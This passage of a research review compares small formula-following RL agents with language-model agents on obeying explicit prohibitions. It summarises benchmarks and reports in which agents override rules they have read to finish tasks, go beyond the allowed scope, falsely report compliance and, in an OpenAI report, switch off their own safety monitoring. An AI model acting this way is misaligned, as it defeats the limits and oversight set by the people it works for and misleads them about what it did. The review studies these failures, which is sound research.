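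NegaBench also provides little evidence about avoidance. All 13 instructions ask the robot to choose another object or another place, and an arm can pass over the chips on its way to the fries without violating the instruction. In the paper's closest task to an avoid clause, a physical robot had to clear a table into a cabinet but leave a diamond where it was. NegaAlign raised success on this task from 1 run in 50 to 50 in 50. However, the robot had already practised clearing the table and leaving the diamond under an affirmative instruction, so it only had to connect new wording to a familiar routine.

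### Software agents that finish a forbidden task

Language models respond to a plain "don't" much better than these robots do. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models describe a word without using certain other words, as in the game Taboo. Without the prohibition, the small model gpt-oss-20b avoided the forbidden words in about 25% of its descriptions. With the prohibition, it avoided them in about 82%, or 97% when it reasoned before answering.

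Violations become much more common when an agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios with this conflict. In one, the agent has to release a payment that needs two signatures and has only one. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent can comply only by stopping and reporting back.

The researchers put the rule either in the user's instruction or only in an internal document that the task points to. They also ran each task with and without pressure to persist, which consisted of instructions to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped early. The table shows average violation rates for 12 open models.

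| Where the rule is | Without pressure to persist | With pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

With the rule in a document and pressure to persist, violation rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. Some of the compliance came from inaction, as with the robot that never breaks a formula because it never leaves bare floor. One model often used no work tools at all.

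The agents had seldom overlooked the rules they broke. When they were under pressure to persist, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. Some then hid the violation. In 12 of its 20 sampled violations, one model falsely reported that it had complied.

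*ContextCov* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes two causes of broken rules. In an omission, the agent doesn't attend to the rule while it works. In an override, it puts something else first, such as finishing the task. Most of the violations Lee and colleagues examined look like overrides.

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can complete only by going outside the scope the client has allowed. The agents broke the stated scope in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Counting only completed tasks, each of which proves a violation, gives 4% to 32%. A language model that read the full records flagged violations in 331 more of the 1,440 runs with a stated scope, and in most of these the agent had apparently gone out of scope without completing the task. Casual and formal wordings of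 the scope produced similar rates, so vague phrasing probably wasn't the main cause.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios, each with a performance target. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30, and it has write access to the patient records. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and some models later judged their own runs unethical. The constraints are often broad legal or ethical duties, so these rates are less direct evidence of how agents respond to an explicit "do not".

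None of these figures estimates how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Caldwell and colleagues describe theirs as an upper bound for cases where a permitted route to the goal exists, and Li and colleagues warn against reading theirs as real incident rates.

#### Rules that a success score misses

*Concordat* (2026) tests a less extreme conflict, in which a customer service agent must get an explicit yes before it changes a booking. The agents never broke this rule with cooperative customers, but with impatient ones, a standard agent broke it in 29 of 128 runs using one model and 13 of 50 using another. The benchmark's usual score doesn't reflect these violations. With the first model, the standard agent passed 13 runs that a more restricted agent failed, and in 11 of them it had made the change without permission. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) finds a similar problem in coding agents, which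 modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks while appearing to do their work.

A high compliance score can also mislead because an agent may obey a rule it would have followed anyway, as when a robot obeys ¬yellow U blue because yellow happens to be behind it. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, checked for this by running coding tasks without the rules. Twelve models followed 72% to 86% of rules overall, but each did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that opposed its usual behaviour. Averages also hide variation between rules. According to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), compliance with single instructions to coding agents is strongly bimodal, with rates clustering at two levels and few in between.

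#### What developers have reported

Developers have described similar behaviour outside benchmarks. Lee and colleagues cite an August 2026 OpenAI report about agents trained to be persistent. These agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve, and increasingly turned to methods they weren't allowed to use.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Both had considered whether to preserve it. One cited an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to switch off automatic security alerts. In temporal logic terms, it treated "not until the search is over" as "never" and counted an alert as a message. OpenAI suggested the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

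These reports show that such failures happen in real use, but they aren't enough to calculate a violation rate because they don't include the number of runs in which agents respected the same limits.

### When the agent has to learn the labels

A formula-following agent normally gets correct labels from the labelling function, whereas an office agent must work out whether a payment lacks a signature. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the agent receives an exact formula but has to learn from images which propositions are true.

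One network predicts which proposition each image shows. A differentiable version of the formula's automaton turns the sequence of predictions into estimated rewards, and training adjusts the network until these match the real rewards of +1, −1 and 0. For example, if a run under ¬lava U egg ends with −1, its last image must show lava. The rest of the agent follows the design of LTL2Action.

Pannacci and colleagues tested it on a Minecraft-style grid and in FlatWorld, and compared it with an agent that received the true labels. The table shows the average undiscounted reward, which is again the success rate minus the violation rate.

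| Tasks | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, with a prohibition | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Grid, with a prohibition, longer than in training | 0.767 | 0.745 |
| FlatWorld, without a prohibition | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| FlatWorld, with a prohibition | −0.008 | 0.002 |
| FlatWorld, with a prohibition, longer than in training | −0.207 | −0.175 |

On the grid, the agent that had to learn the labels did almost as well as the one given the true labels. In FlatWorld, both agents failed to learn the tasks with a prohibition, although the learned labels were more than 95% accurate. A reward near zero could come from an agent that does nothing or from one that succeeds and violates equally often. But the reward of −0.175 in the last row means that even the agent with true labels violated the formula in at least 17.5% of runs.

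Correct labels are therefore not enough to ensure avoidance. The FlatWorld agents never learned a policy that reached the goal while avoiding the hazard. The language-model agents that wrote a rule down and then broke it are a different case, because they could have complied by stopping.

On the grid, the agent also learned the labels faster from tasks with a prohibition, because each violation gave it information about the images it had just seen. Tasks without a prohibition gave no such information until the agent had completed the whole formula. The agent therefore learned what lava looks like partly by walking into it. Learning this way is harmless in a simulation, but a robot that did so in a kitchen with knives could cause harm.

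### How far the small agents resemble the larger ones

One reason to use small agents as a model is that little can go wrong in their environments. Each formula has one meaning, the labels are correct, and no second authority competes with the person who wrote the task. Agents still violate avoid clauses, so an agent can break an explicit prohibition without vague wording, mistaken perception or self-justification.

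Larger systems may share the remaining conditions. Small agents earn their positive reward by finishing, and success rates don't separate their violations from other failures. Their training often includes few episodes in which the prohibition matters. The robots in NegaBench are an extreme case, since their demonstrations contained no negated instructions. *Concordat* shows how a scoring rule can count a violation as a success, and an agent trained on such a score would learn to break the confirmation rule.

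A remedy also seems to carry over. The more restricted agent in *Concordat* made no unconfirmed change in any run. The drawback was that it handed customers over to a human after repeated refusals, much as LTL-Transfer aborts a task when it has no suitable skill. Researchers can also retrain small agents many times with only the penalty changed, which would be far more expensive with a large language model.

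The argument against the comparison is that most of the language-model agents had read the rule, many had written it down, and complying required no skill. The small agents' violations seem to come largely from imprecise steering or from networks that use the formula badly, and further training reduces them. More capable language models don't reliably commit fewer violations. Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate had risen in four product families and fallen in five.

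The small agents, whose formulas don't distinguish between the person who sets the goal and the person who sets the limits, also have no counterpart to the strongest effect in Lee and colleagues' results. Moving a rule from the user's instruction to a document raised violations by more than 27 percentage points without changing the rule's content. The gap between LTL2Action and DeepLTL, which receive the same prohibition in different forms, has a different cause. LTL2Action's network has trouble extracting the prohibition from the formula, while the office agents extracted it and gave it less weight than the user's request.

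Evidence about training is even weaker. Lee and colleagues used prompts to induce persistence and didn't retrain any model, so their results can't show that rewards for completion cause the violations. Huang and colleagues found that coding agents' failures concentrate on rules that demand action. We would expect prohibitions to be the weak point if language models learned rules the way small agents appear to learn avoidance, with goals first and prohibitions later.

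The objections are stronger for office and coding agents than for robots. NegaBench's robots fail much as the agents in the two-object tests did, by going to the named object, so the small experiments are a good model for them. Language-model agents more often override a rule they have understood. The closest parallel in the small experiments is the calculation comparing a risky route with a safe one, but the measurements gave little evidence that small agents violate formulas mainly because of that trade-off. The small experiments suggest a hypothesis about overrides but don't provide a clear example of one.

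Part of the difficulty is that the two groups of agents face different tests. LetterWorld and ZoneEnv usually leave a safe path to the goal, while the office and security benchmarks remove it. Researchers could put a small agent in a layout where yellow surrounds blue and count how often it crosses yellow to reach blue. Standing still earns more training reward than crossing, so a crossing would show that the agent pursues the goal even when doing so earns less reward.

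Researchers could test the two-route calculation on language-model agents by giving them a task with a permitted route and varying that route's length. The calculation predicts that agents would break the rule more often as the permitted route got longer. If they broke it only when no permitted route existed, the calculation would be a poor model of their behavior.
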